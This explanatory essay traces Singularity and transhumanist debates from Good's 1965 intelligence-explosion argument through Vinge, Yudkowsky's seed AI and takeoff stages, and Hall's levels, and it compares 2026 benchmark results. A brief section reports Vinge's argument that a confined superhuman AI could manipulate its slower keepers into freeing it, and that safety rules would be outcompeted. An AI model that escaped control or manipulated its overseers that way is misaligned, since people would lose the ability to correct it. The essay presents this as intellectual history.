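# From Infrahuman to Superhuman AI: Early Transhumanist and Singularity Thinking on the Path and Its Speed

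## Who these writers were and what they meant by the Singularity

Between about 1993 and 2003, a small group of futurists, programmers and academics debated what would happen if someone built an AI that could improve its own design. Some of them thought such a system could start as an infrahuman AI, meaning one whose general ability is below a human's, and make itself superhuman. They disagreed over whether this would take hours or decades. This mattered because a system that might become superhuman in an afternoon would need safety work much earlier than one that took thirty years. They called the change that greater-than-human intelligence would bring "the Singularity", though they used the word in at least three ways.

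Most of these writers were transhumanists, who believe that people can and should use technology to overcome limits of the human body and mind, such as ageing and fixed intelligence. Transhumanists discussed AI alongside cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), molecular nanotechnology and the uploading of human minds to computers.

### The mailing lists and the institute

The movement argued mostly by email. Its main forum was the Extropians list, which opened in 1991 and became the discussion list of the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded the following year. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, credits the list with hundreds of discussions in which subscribers proposed ideas that better-known writers later developed in public. The subscribers had agreed to keep the early years private, and Muehlhauser thought it nearly impossible to get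 everyone's permission to release them. He dated the start of the public archive to 1998, but conceded that he had probably got the year wrong after a reader pointed out that it also holds posts from 1996 and 1997. Because there is little public record of the first half of the 1990s, it is hard to be confident about who first made an argument that appears in 1998.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979 and working outside any university, joined the Extropians list as a teenager and became the most persistent advocate of a fast, AI-driven Singularity. In April 1999 he started a list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, praised the Extropians for "concentrated future shock" but noted a repeated complaint that they spent too little time on what to do now. He later ran another list, SL4, named after "Shock Level 4", the highest level on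 his scale of how startling a person finds future technology. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with moderators who preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence grew out of the same circle. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. It had sold its annual conference to Singularity University and agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two organizations (MIRI 2013).

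The group was small. In his primer *What is the Singularity?* (2001), the futurist John Smart estimated that only "a few tens of thousands" of people had met the idea, mostly through the web, and far fewer wrote about it. But the group had contacts in established science. In 1998 Robin Hanson, an economist then on a health-policy fellowship at Berkeley, organised a debate on Vinge's version of the idea. The 34 invitees listed in Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* include the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian, though only 13 of the 34 sent comments.

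These writers published mostly on mailing lists and personal web pages, without peer review. One exception was Bostrom, a member of Oxford's philosophy faculty, who wrote *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) for a conference volume. All of them wrote before anyone had built an AI system with general ability. In 1998, Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, chose Deep Blue, a computer that only played chess, as his example of what machines could do. Nobody could check claims about self-improving AI against a working case, so the writers argued from definitions, trends in computer hardware and analogies with evolution.

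### Good's argument of 1965

The argument that they all started from was already a generation old. I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. His paper began as talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note of his that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post, reprints. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of the paper concerns the brain and the physical basis of meaning. The passage that made it famous is only a few sentences long, and it runs as follows:

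1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

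Two features of this argument shaped the later debate. First, Good didn't say how fast the process would go. His word "explosion" suggests speed, but the four steps don't establish whether the chain of designs would take a week or a century. Second, he began the chain with a machine already far more intelligent than any human, so the argument as he stated it in 1965 doesn't address whether a weaker machine could start the process.

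Good had earlier put this more loosely. In a 1959 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the process begins once a machine is "good enough" to be set to work on a better one, but Good didn't specify how good that is. The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to the same idea in lectures in 1949. He proposed a critical level of complexity for automata, or self-operating machines. Automata below this level can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build more complex and capable ones, in a process that can become "explosive". Von Neumann was discussing self-reproducing machines, not intelligence, but his threshold is the nearest precursor of the later idea that an AI short of human level might pass a threshold and then keep improving without help.

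Good also guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the idea and popularized it. He wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and a slightly changed version appeared in the *Whole Earth Review* the same year. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030.

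Vinge did not tie the event to AI alone. He listed four routes to it:

- Developers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that one may reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

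All but the last of these routes depend largely on better computers, and Vinge drew his dates mainly from the steady improvement of hardware. He offered very little argument that AI would go from human level to beyond it. He wrote that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that they can construct something more intelligent soon after.

He based his case for rapid change afterwards on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. Humans can simulate "what if" cases in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as large as the one between humans and other animals. He expected progress to include creating still more intelligent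 beings, on ever shorter time scales. He admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or a day after the event.

Vinge devoted much of the essay to human augmentation, which he called Intelligence Amplification or IA. He thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He proposed projects that a computer science department could start at the time, such as chess tournaments for joint human and computer teams. He had hoped to find that IA was also clearly safer, but reported that he had not. Amplified individuals might form a "sinister elite", and humans have inherited from evolution a tendency toward deadly competition that a mind built from scratch might lack.

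Vinge was no more hopeful about control. Eric Drexler, the writer on nanotechnology, had suggested that people could confine a superhuman machine and examine its results safely. In reply, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He also doubted that building rules into the machine's mind would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the more able machines. For the same reason, he thought a country that outlawed the technology would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

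Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never come. At a workshop on machine intelligence in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, in which case the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of up to ten billion. If that minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

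### Three meanings of one word

Vinge's readers interpreted him in different ways, and by the end of the 1990s "Singularity" could mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a runaway acceleration of technical change, or a point past which nobody can predict the future.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He knew that von Neumann had spoken of an "essential singularity" in history, in a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, but he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind.

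Smart saw acceleration as central to the idea. He defined the Singularity as the time, some 20 to 140 years off, when technological change becomes "effectively instantaneous" from the standpoint of biological humans. He traced the trend back through brains and genes to the first molecules, and treated AI as its latest stage.

The idea of a limit to prediction also comes from Vinge, who noticed it as a science-fiction writer. Writers in the genre had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" much nearer the present, because an author cannot write convincingly about characters far more intelligent than the author. Smart rejected this part of Vinge's idea outright. Others on the Extropians list thought it overdrawn, and *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes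 two of the better replies. Finney took up the comparison of humans facing posthumans with insects facing humans. He pointed out that a butterfly does not understand human society, yet it predicts well enough that a large animal may be a threat, and it keeps away. People might likewise foresee some things about minds they could not understand. Damien Sullivan, another member, argued that companies already make things no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747, so by one reading of the word the Singularity had already happened.

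The confusion surfaced on the list on 30 July 2001, when a member named Spike Jones was puzzled to find Yudkowsky defining the Singularity as the point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. Jones did not see why even a very capable machine would automatically lead to runaway improvement, because he could not tell what would motivate it. Newstrom (2001), in *What is the singularity?*, replied that the word had originally been more general. He wrote that any exponential curve soon becomes almost vertical, and nobody can predict what comes after that. Self-modifying AI was one possible cause among many, along with runaway nanotechnology and even the end of the universe. He suspected that some people had decided AI was the most likely cause and had then redefined the word to refer to it.

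In *Re: What is the singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2001) reposted a letter he had published in a programming magazine the year before. By his account, Vinge was the first to use the word about the future, and meant the difficulty of foreseeing a world that contains beings more intelligent than oneself. Other people then tried to calculate a date from hardware trends. Yudkowsky and others speculated "half-seriously" about growth that reaches infinity. They reasoned that if computing speed doubles every two years, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. He complained that people eventually applied the word to any graph that shoots upwards. He insisted that it "really means" the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of prediction.

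Both men were partly right about the history. Yudkowsky overlooked von Neumann, whose remark about accelerating progress predates Vinge's work and supports Newstrom. But the passage Yudkowsky quoted from Vinge does tie the word "Singularity" to greater intelligence, and most of the group had learned the word from Vinge. Newstrom was mistaken about the mathematics. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years and is still finite at every later date. Its curve never becomes vertical, and the point where it seems to do so depends on the scale of the graph. Yudkowsky's series is different because its intervals of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would have to happen within that time. This doesn't establish that anything real could follow such a series.

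How much AI matters depends on what the Singularity means. If it means the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, an AI's rise from below human level to above it is one of the few ways the Singularity can happen, and the speed of that rise is a central question. AI is one contributor among several if the Singularity means acceleration in general.

Hanson had tried to settle the matter in 1998 by asking Vinge. Vinge reduced his view to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that the progress it brings would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. He added that the change might come through a hard takeoff or a soft one, or not at all. Hanson gave up, somewhat exasperated. As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and would not defend his opinions about how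 soon or how fast. That seems a little harsh, since Vinge had published dates, but it fairly described the state of the argument, in which anyone who claimed the change would take hours, or decades, still had to supply the reasons.

### Chronology, 1965 to 2003

- 1965: Good publishes his argument for an intelligence explosion.
- 1991: The Extropians list opens.
- 1993: Vinge presents *The Coming Technological Singularity*.
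- 1996: Yudkowsky writes *Staring into the Singularity*, his first widely noticed essay on the subject.
- 1998: Hanson edits the critical discussion of Vinge's concept, and the Extropians carry it on in September.
- 2000: Yudkowsky expands *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his first long account of "seed AI" (an AI built to improve its own design), and co-founds the Singularity Institute.
- 2001: Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to design an AI that stays beneficial to humans while it improves itself.
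- 2002: Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, argues for speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.
- 2003: Bostrom publishes *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on the ethics of creating machines far more capable than humans.

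## Infrahuman, human-equivalent and superhuman: is there one scale?

Any claim about how quickly an AI would pass human level assumes that such a level exists. An infrahuman AI has less general ability than a human, even if it outperforms humans in narrow fields. A human-equivalent AI roughly matches a human overall, though its strengths and weaknesses may differ. A superhuman AI, which writers of the period often called "transhuman AI", is well beyond humans in general ability.

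Infrahuman, human-equivalent and superhuman are points on one scale only if someone can combine a mind's many abilities into a single amount. Suppose a tester scores a person and a machine at chess, conversation, arithmetic and so on. If the machine does at least as well in every field and better in some, it ranks above the person by any sensible measure. If it does better in some and worse in others, someone has to decide how much each field counts, and that choice can reverse the ranking.

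### Yudkowsky's objection to "human-equivalent"

In Part III of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for a book on artificial general intelligence, Yudkowsky (2002) sorted AI systems by overall intelligence. "Tool-level" AI does what its programmers directly specify, or learns in a single domain by a method they fixed beforehand. "Prehuman" AI behaves in some mind-like ways, but its intelligence is not a significant part of what humans have. He thought a general kitchen robot might qualify as a "prehuman chef", but a toaster oven would not. "Infrahuman" AI has the same basic character as human intelligence but is substantially inferior overall, though it may excel in a few domains. As a test, he suggested asking whether people who talk to the AI recognise a mind at the other end. This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "infrahuman", because it excludes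 AI that is weaker than a human but works in an alien way.

His list stops there, with no human-equivalent level. He called human equivalence a "chimera", meaning both a mythical creature and an awkward hybrid. He based this on two separate claims, one about balance and one about time.

The claim about balance is that we should not expect an AI to have the same strengths and weaknesses as a person, because machines and brains differ in their hardware and origins. By the time an AI matched humans in its weakest field, it would probably be far better than them in its strongest.

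The claim about time is that AI would not stay in the human range for long. Yudkowsky argued for it roughly as follows:

1. Evolutionary history gives no sign that human intelligence is a maximum. People observe intelligence at this level because *Homo sapiens* was the first hominid able to study the matter at all.
2. Even if evolution had reached a limit with neurons, it would be a coincidence if programmers working with transistors met the same limit.
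3. An AI can advance in several ways, for instance through more hardware or a better design. To remain at human level for an extended period, it would have to meet an obstacle in all of them at once, at exactly the level humans happen to occupy.
4. So infrahuman AI and superhuman AI could each last, but human-equivalent AI could not.

The argument about time proves less than he wanted. It makes it unlikely that progress will stop at human level, but progress could still pass through that level slowly. To conclude that AI won't stay there long, he needed a premise about speed, and he admitted in the same discussion that he had "no idea how fast progress will occur" once an AI can keep improving itself. The argument also assumes that nothing ties a machine's abilities to the human level, but learning largely from human writing does create such a tie.

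### What machines might have that brains lack

The claim about balance rests on a list of advantages that minds in general could have over human minds. Yudkowsky presented these as probable, and warned that the strengths of ordinary computer programs would not necessarily carry over to a real AI. The main ones are:

- Serial speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a computer chip in 2002 could execute billions of steps one after another.
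- Access to its own workings. People can think about their thoughts, but they can't inspect or alter single neurons, or watch themselves form a memory. An AI might be able to do the equivalent.
- A sense for code. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who places one pixel at a time. An AI with a built-in faculty for perceiving code might program better than people while its general intelligence was still below theirs.
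- Room for more hardware. By his figures, the prefrontal part of the brain grew about sixfold over the five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. If computing power doubles every 18 months, computers cover the same ground in 3.9 years.
- Exact copying and sharing. Computers can store and reproduce patterns without loss, so AIs might pass skills and memories to each other directly. They might also merge into one large mind. Six humans have a fair advantage over one human, he remarked, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.
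- A mixture of deliberate and automatic thought, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could write a search program and feed its results into his intuition about the board.
- Freedom from what evolution left behind, such as boredom at tax time, and access to designs that evolution could never reach because each small step has to pay for itself.

He added recursive self-improvement, which depends on several of the others.

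He also credited humans with some 100 trillion synapses working in parallel, built-in support for recognising patterns, and a long record as "proven software". The difference in serial speed is the most striking item on the list and the easiest to misread. A chip that takes a billion steps a second is five million times faster than neurons that fire 200 times a second, but one step on a chip does less than a whole brain does in the time its neurons take to fire once. An AI would have to use much of its serial speed to imitate the brain's parallel operation. He therefore expected the largest gains in simple, routine thinking, and said only that an AI's full intelligence might also run substantially faster, given enough hardware.

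Serial speed helps with a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before, while copying an AI helps with a job that many workers can share. An AI could therefore be far ahead in one respect and ordinary in the other.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge had already separated speed from quality in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that thinks like a human's but faster, such as that of the prisoner who outwits his slow masters. "Strong superhumanity" meant something more than a faster human-equivalent mind, though he found it hard to say what. He asked whether a dog's mind, run so fast that it lived through a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. He evidently thought not, although he allowed that the outcome might differ if someone rewired the dog's mind first. Most speculation about superintelligence seemed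 to him to assume the weak kind, but he believed the strong kind was the better guide to life after the Singularity.

Vinge's dog is a good example of how extra speed can't give a mind an ability it entirely lacks. But the example doesn't show that humans lack some ability in the way that dogs lack language, and Vinge gave no independent reason to think they do.

J. Storrs Hall leaned the other way in *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of his 2007 book on the future of AI. He held that human intelligence is "universal", and that people could understand any specific thing even the most advanced AI did but would fall behind because it did so much. On this view, the difference between human and superhuman intelligence would be mostly one of quantity, and a single scale would come fairly close to working. If Vinge was right, the scale breaks somewhere above the human range. Neither could settle this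 by argument, since the only general intelligence anyone had studied closely was human.

### Hall's stages

Hall proposed four stages, which he named with Greek prefixes. "Hypohuman" AI is below human intelligence and under human rule, and he put most AI of his day in this class. "Diahuman" AI, from the Greek for "through" or "across", comes next. "Epihuman" AI is just above the range of individual humans, and "hyperhuman" AI is productive on the scale of the whole human race. He also used "parahuman" for AI built to work closely with people and "allohuman" for AI with senses or motives unlike those of humans. These two terms describe kinds of mind and can apply at any level.

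Diahuman is the most useful of these terms. Hall chose it over "human-equivalent" because he thought the idea of equivalence was misleading when machines had already passed the human range at chess but had not yet reached it at reading and writing. The term describes a phase of development in which AI's abilities cross the human range at different times. He thought AI was entering the early part of this phase in 2007. Its core would be the arrival of AI that could learn on its own, and towards the end AIs would also decide what they needed to learn.

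This avoids the false precision of a single point, but the choice of abilities still matters. Hall conceded that it is hard to say which ones are important. If arithmetic counts, the phase began with the first calculators. Its end is a little more definite, since it comes when the last important ability passes human level, but people can disagree about which abilities are important.

His epihuman stage shows how far speed and numbers alone might go. He asked the reader to imagine either the ten smartest people they knew, with their egos removed and each copied a hundred times, or one very bright person given a thousand times as long for any task. He treated these as equivalent, but they aren't quite, because a thousand people can't finish in a day what takes one person a thousand days if each day's work depends on the day before.

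Hall derived the factor of a thousand from Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips. He predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI that could learn, the same software would run a thousand times as fast on hardware of the same cost. That requires computing power to double every year. At Yudkowsky's rate of one doubling every 18 months, the software would run about a hundred times as fast after ten years and a thousand times as fast after fifteen.

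### Levels within a single domain

Yudkowsky and others later defined the levels one domain at a time. The fullest version is Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. It compares an AI with its programmers or operators, and illustrates most of the levels with computer chess. The text, as LessWrong reproduces it, gives these examples:

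| Level | Meaning within one domain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its operators can't | Chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Weaker, but finds some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Sometimes wins and sometimes loses | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | Performs as well as exceptionally competent people | Chess just before 1996 |
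| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing | Chess in about 2016 |
| Optimal | Perfect performance | Checkers in 2007 |

The entry rejects "human-equivalent" because, as Yudkowsky had argued earlier, the term suggests a human-like balance of abilities. It also advises against "human-level", partly because the phrase often derails conversations. Even within one domain, the levels don't always come in the same order. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so perfect play isn't superhuman in that game. An AI might play well enough to shock human masters and still occasionally make a move they can see is wrong.

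A related entry, Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, last updated in 2016, compares the AI with humans at large. It calls an AI "weakly superhuman" if the AI beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. Vinge used the same phrase in an unrelated sense, for a fast mind. The entry defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. This definition doesn't require weighting the domains, because a system that is ahead in all of them is ahead under any weighting. An AI that is ahead in some domains and behind in others is harder to place on a single scale.

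### A chess program and a fast copy of a person

A chess program of 2006 was superhuman at chess, but few people would object to calling it infrahuman overall. Yudkowsky described a mind's abilities as a surface with hills and spikes, and noted that a spike in learning or self-improvement tends to raise the rest of the surface. A spike in chess doesn't have this effect, and he thought Deep Blue's method was very different from a human player's and would not generalise outside chess. Giving chess little weight in the overall judgement therefore need not be arbitrary, since some abilities make others easier to acquire.

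The chess dates also bear on his claim about time. Home computers played as well as strong amateurs in 1991, and by 2006 the best programs always won, so machines took about fifteen years to cross the upper part of the human range. This is only an indirect test, because chess programs didn't redesign themselves and human programmers made most of the improvements. But it shows that a machine can spend years in the human range of a field without anything special keeping it there.

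A computer copy of an average person that runs a thousand times as fast as the original would have exactly a human's strengths and weaknesses, so it is the one AI that "human-equivalent" describes literally. Yet it is weakly superhuman by Vinge's definition, and by Hall's arithmetic it could produce the intellectual output of a human lifetime in a couple of weeks.

The copy's level in any domain depends on how much time the test allows. In a chess game with no time to study beforehand, the copy plays like an average person who never runs short of thinking time, and a master would still beat it. If everyone gets a year to prepare, the copy gets a thousand subjective years of practice and might do very well. Whether it could then produce original physics is the same question Vinge asked about the dog, applied to a human mind.

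### A frontier system of 2026

By 2026 there were general systems to test these ideas on. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is a clear case because its results in mathematics differ so much from its results in everyday research work.

The mathematics results come largely from FrontierMath, a set of problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch described the hardest level, Tier 4, as 50 short research projects by professors and postdocs, some of which might defeat AI "for decades", in a passage that *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes. Progress was much faster than that:

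- In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.
- In May, the system that *AI co-mathematician* describes solved 23 of 48 problems in a blind test by Epoch.
- In June, Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on a corrected edition, as The Decoder reported.
- In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% on the corrected edition.

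The early and late scores aren't strictly comparable. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that an AI-assisted review by Epoch in May flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers. Epoch then issued a corrected set. The rise is still far too large for the corrections alone to explain.

The format of the problems is a more serious limit. Each answer has to be a single exact number, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who contributed to Tier 4. This makes answers easy to mark, but the system doesn't have to write a proof or find a question worth asking. Epoch has since tried a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. The AIs had to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can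 check. Astra solved two (3%) and the others solved none. People had not solved these problems either, so the low score doesn't put Astra below human level. Astra scores near the top of one test and near the bottom of another, and neither result shows where it stands relative to mathematicians as a whole.

The research figures are more modest. In September, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that, over the previous six months, the agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a small part of what the agents did.

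In November, OpenAI published newer estimates of how often its agents complete tasks on their own. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could account for part of the gain. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for inference systems, the software that runs a finished model. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that programming would be a field in which machines could pull ahead early, although Astra has no built-in sense for code of the kind he imagined.

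A person who could solve nearly every Tier 4 problem would be an exceptional mathematician, and colleagues would trust them to work alone for an afternoon. Those two abilities usually go together in people, but they did not in the systems of 2026, much as Yudkowsky's claim about balance would lead one to expect.

Even a comparison between two AIs can depend on how benchmarks are weighted. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Scores can also depend on the software around a model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that let it keep more of its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's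 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### What it can mean to cross human level

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on around this time as when artificial general intelligence was created. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, replied that a near-perfect score on its test did not prove that, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The two sides would have to agree on which abilities count before more benchmark scores could resolve their disagreement.

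"Crossing human level" has a clear meaning when the speaker specifies a task, a standard of comparison and the test conditions. For example, we can roughly date when computers crossed the level of chess masters. The phrase can also refer to Hall's diahuman phase, if the speaker lists the abilities being compared. On most such lists, AI was still in that phase at the end of 2026. The phrase can't refer to a single moment when AI as a whole matches people, unless an AI has a human balance of abilities, as a copied brain would.

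The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require a moment when AI becomes human-equivalent overall. Good's reasoning depends only on his ultraintelligent machine's skill at designing machines. An AI might surpass people at that job while still infrahuman overall, or surpass them in most other fields and still depend on them to design its successor.

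## How an infrahuman system was supposed to become superhuman

Good's 1965 argument begins with a machine, built by people, that already surpasses every human at everything. Other early writers were less definite about the starting point. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes Marvin Minsky's 1966 prediction that "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement. Minsky found it hard to say how close this threshold was, and he didn't place it at human level.

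The Singularity Institute's writers placed the starting point lower. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) called for a "seed AI" that would be "initially dumber than human". It would redesign itself to become more intelligent, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it surpassed human ability.

### The argument in steps

Put together from several of these texts, the seed AI argument goes as follows:

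1. Designing software, including AI, is an intellectual skill, so an AI could have it.
2. An AI is a program, and a program can inspect and change its own code.
3. Some useful changes take less than human-level general ability.
4. A change that makes the AI more capable can also make it better at finding further changes.
5. Nothing halts this process at human level.
6. So an AI that starts below human level could improve itself until it is far above it.

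Good also relied on the claim that design is an intellectual skill. The seed AI argument adds the claim that a program can usefully change itself while its general ability is still below a human's. If that claim were false, programmers would have to build a human-level AI by hand before self-improvement could begin. The conclusion also requires the AI to reach a point, which we can call the takeoff threshold, where it can keep improving without significant further help from people.

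In his 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect self-improvement to start early. Evolution has no foresight, so every part of the brain had to be useful before the next could build on it. General intelligence therefore came last, after most of the brain's complexity had evolved. Human designers can plan ahead and combine crude versions of all the necessary parts from the start. The result might be a "complete but imbecilic mind", but he argued that whatever intelligence it had would immediately become a tool for building more.

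This makes it plausible that an AI could be general before it is clever, but it doesn't show that a very unintelligent AI would be any good at designing minds, which very able people find difficult even after years of training.

### The three stages

Yudkowsky (2001) expected the work to go in three stages, which he described in *Milestones for GISAI*, a post to the SL4 list on 5 August.

Stage I is "the reach for general intelligence", and people do most of the work. The programmers get the separate parts running, then get them to produce a single "choreographed" thought together. They plan every detail of this thought beforehand, but the machinery that produces it is general, with no special-case code. Next they write symbols by hand, such as "three billiard balls" and later "number". They then delete a symbol and put the AI in a simulated world where the symbol would be useful, to see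 if the AI forms it again unaided. Yudkowsky expected "number" to be extremely difficult. He guessed that the programmers could teach the AI tic-tac-toe about halfway through. Meanwhile, simple rules would improve other simple rules in the background with no understanding involved, so he called the self-modification in this stage unintelligent.

In stage II, the AI uses its general intelligence to change itself. It comes to understand its own design and replaces the programmers' code with its own machine code (the basic instructions a processor carries out). After that, he wrote, the work "begins to look more like teaching and less like programming".

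In stage III, the AI's skills, especially in design, rise to human levels, or it acquires more hardware, or both, until the Singularity. He thought this stage would probably go faster than the other two. It might take more human input in total, but people would be explaining things to the AI instead of writing code.

A seed AI was therefore supposed to start with a good deal already built in. In 1999 Yudkowsky thought the programming was too much for any single project with realistic funding, so he proposed sharing it among an open-source effort and a whole AI industry. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note withdrawing much of this. He now thought that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private team to build one with fewer resources.

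### When a takeoff could begin

The 2001 post gives three answers to this question, each for a different purpose:

- A cautious forecaster should assume that "humanstyle" intelligence arrives only in stage III, after "a heck of a lot of work".
- Someone working on safety should assume that a hard takeoff could begin in stage II or even in stage I.
- Yudkowsky's own guess was that it would begin after the AI had humanstyle intelligence but "significantly before" it was human-equivalent.

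He used "hard takeoff" to mean self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and doesn't stop until the AI is well past human intelligence.

Forecasters and safety designers make different assumptions because they guard against different mistakes. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explains this with a toll bridge. Someone estimating the bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, but someone designing it should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster would assume that self-improvement takes off only near human-equivalent intelligence, and a cautious designer would assume that it could start in systems with no general intelligence at all. The designer's assumption is a safety margin, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a prediction.

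He gave only part of a reason for his own guess. He said he knew how to build many things that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but he didn't know which of them were necessary. AIs have advantages that humans lack, so an AI might take off without some ability that human thought requires. That is a good reason not to rule out an early takeoff, but it isn't evidence that one is likely. His guess makes more sense given his view that an AI with a built-in sense for code might program better than people while its general intelligence was still below theirs.

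### Eurisko

The 1999 plan calls the program Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any AI". Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976 as the successor to AM, his program for discovering mathematical concepts.

AM ran on heuristics, rules of thumb about what is worth trying. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 account of the project, attributed AM's success to a lucky match between mathematics and the programming language Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made small changes to it. For example, it could take the definition of "set of sets", replace "set" with "list", and get a working definition of something more general. Many mathematical ideas are short when written in Lisp, so these changes often produced another real idea. But as AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and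 the same kinds of change seldom produced anything useful.

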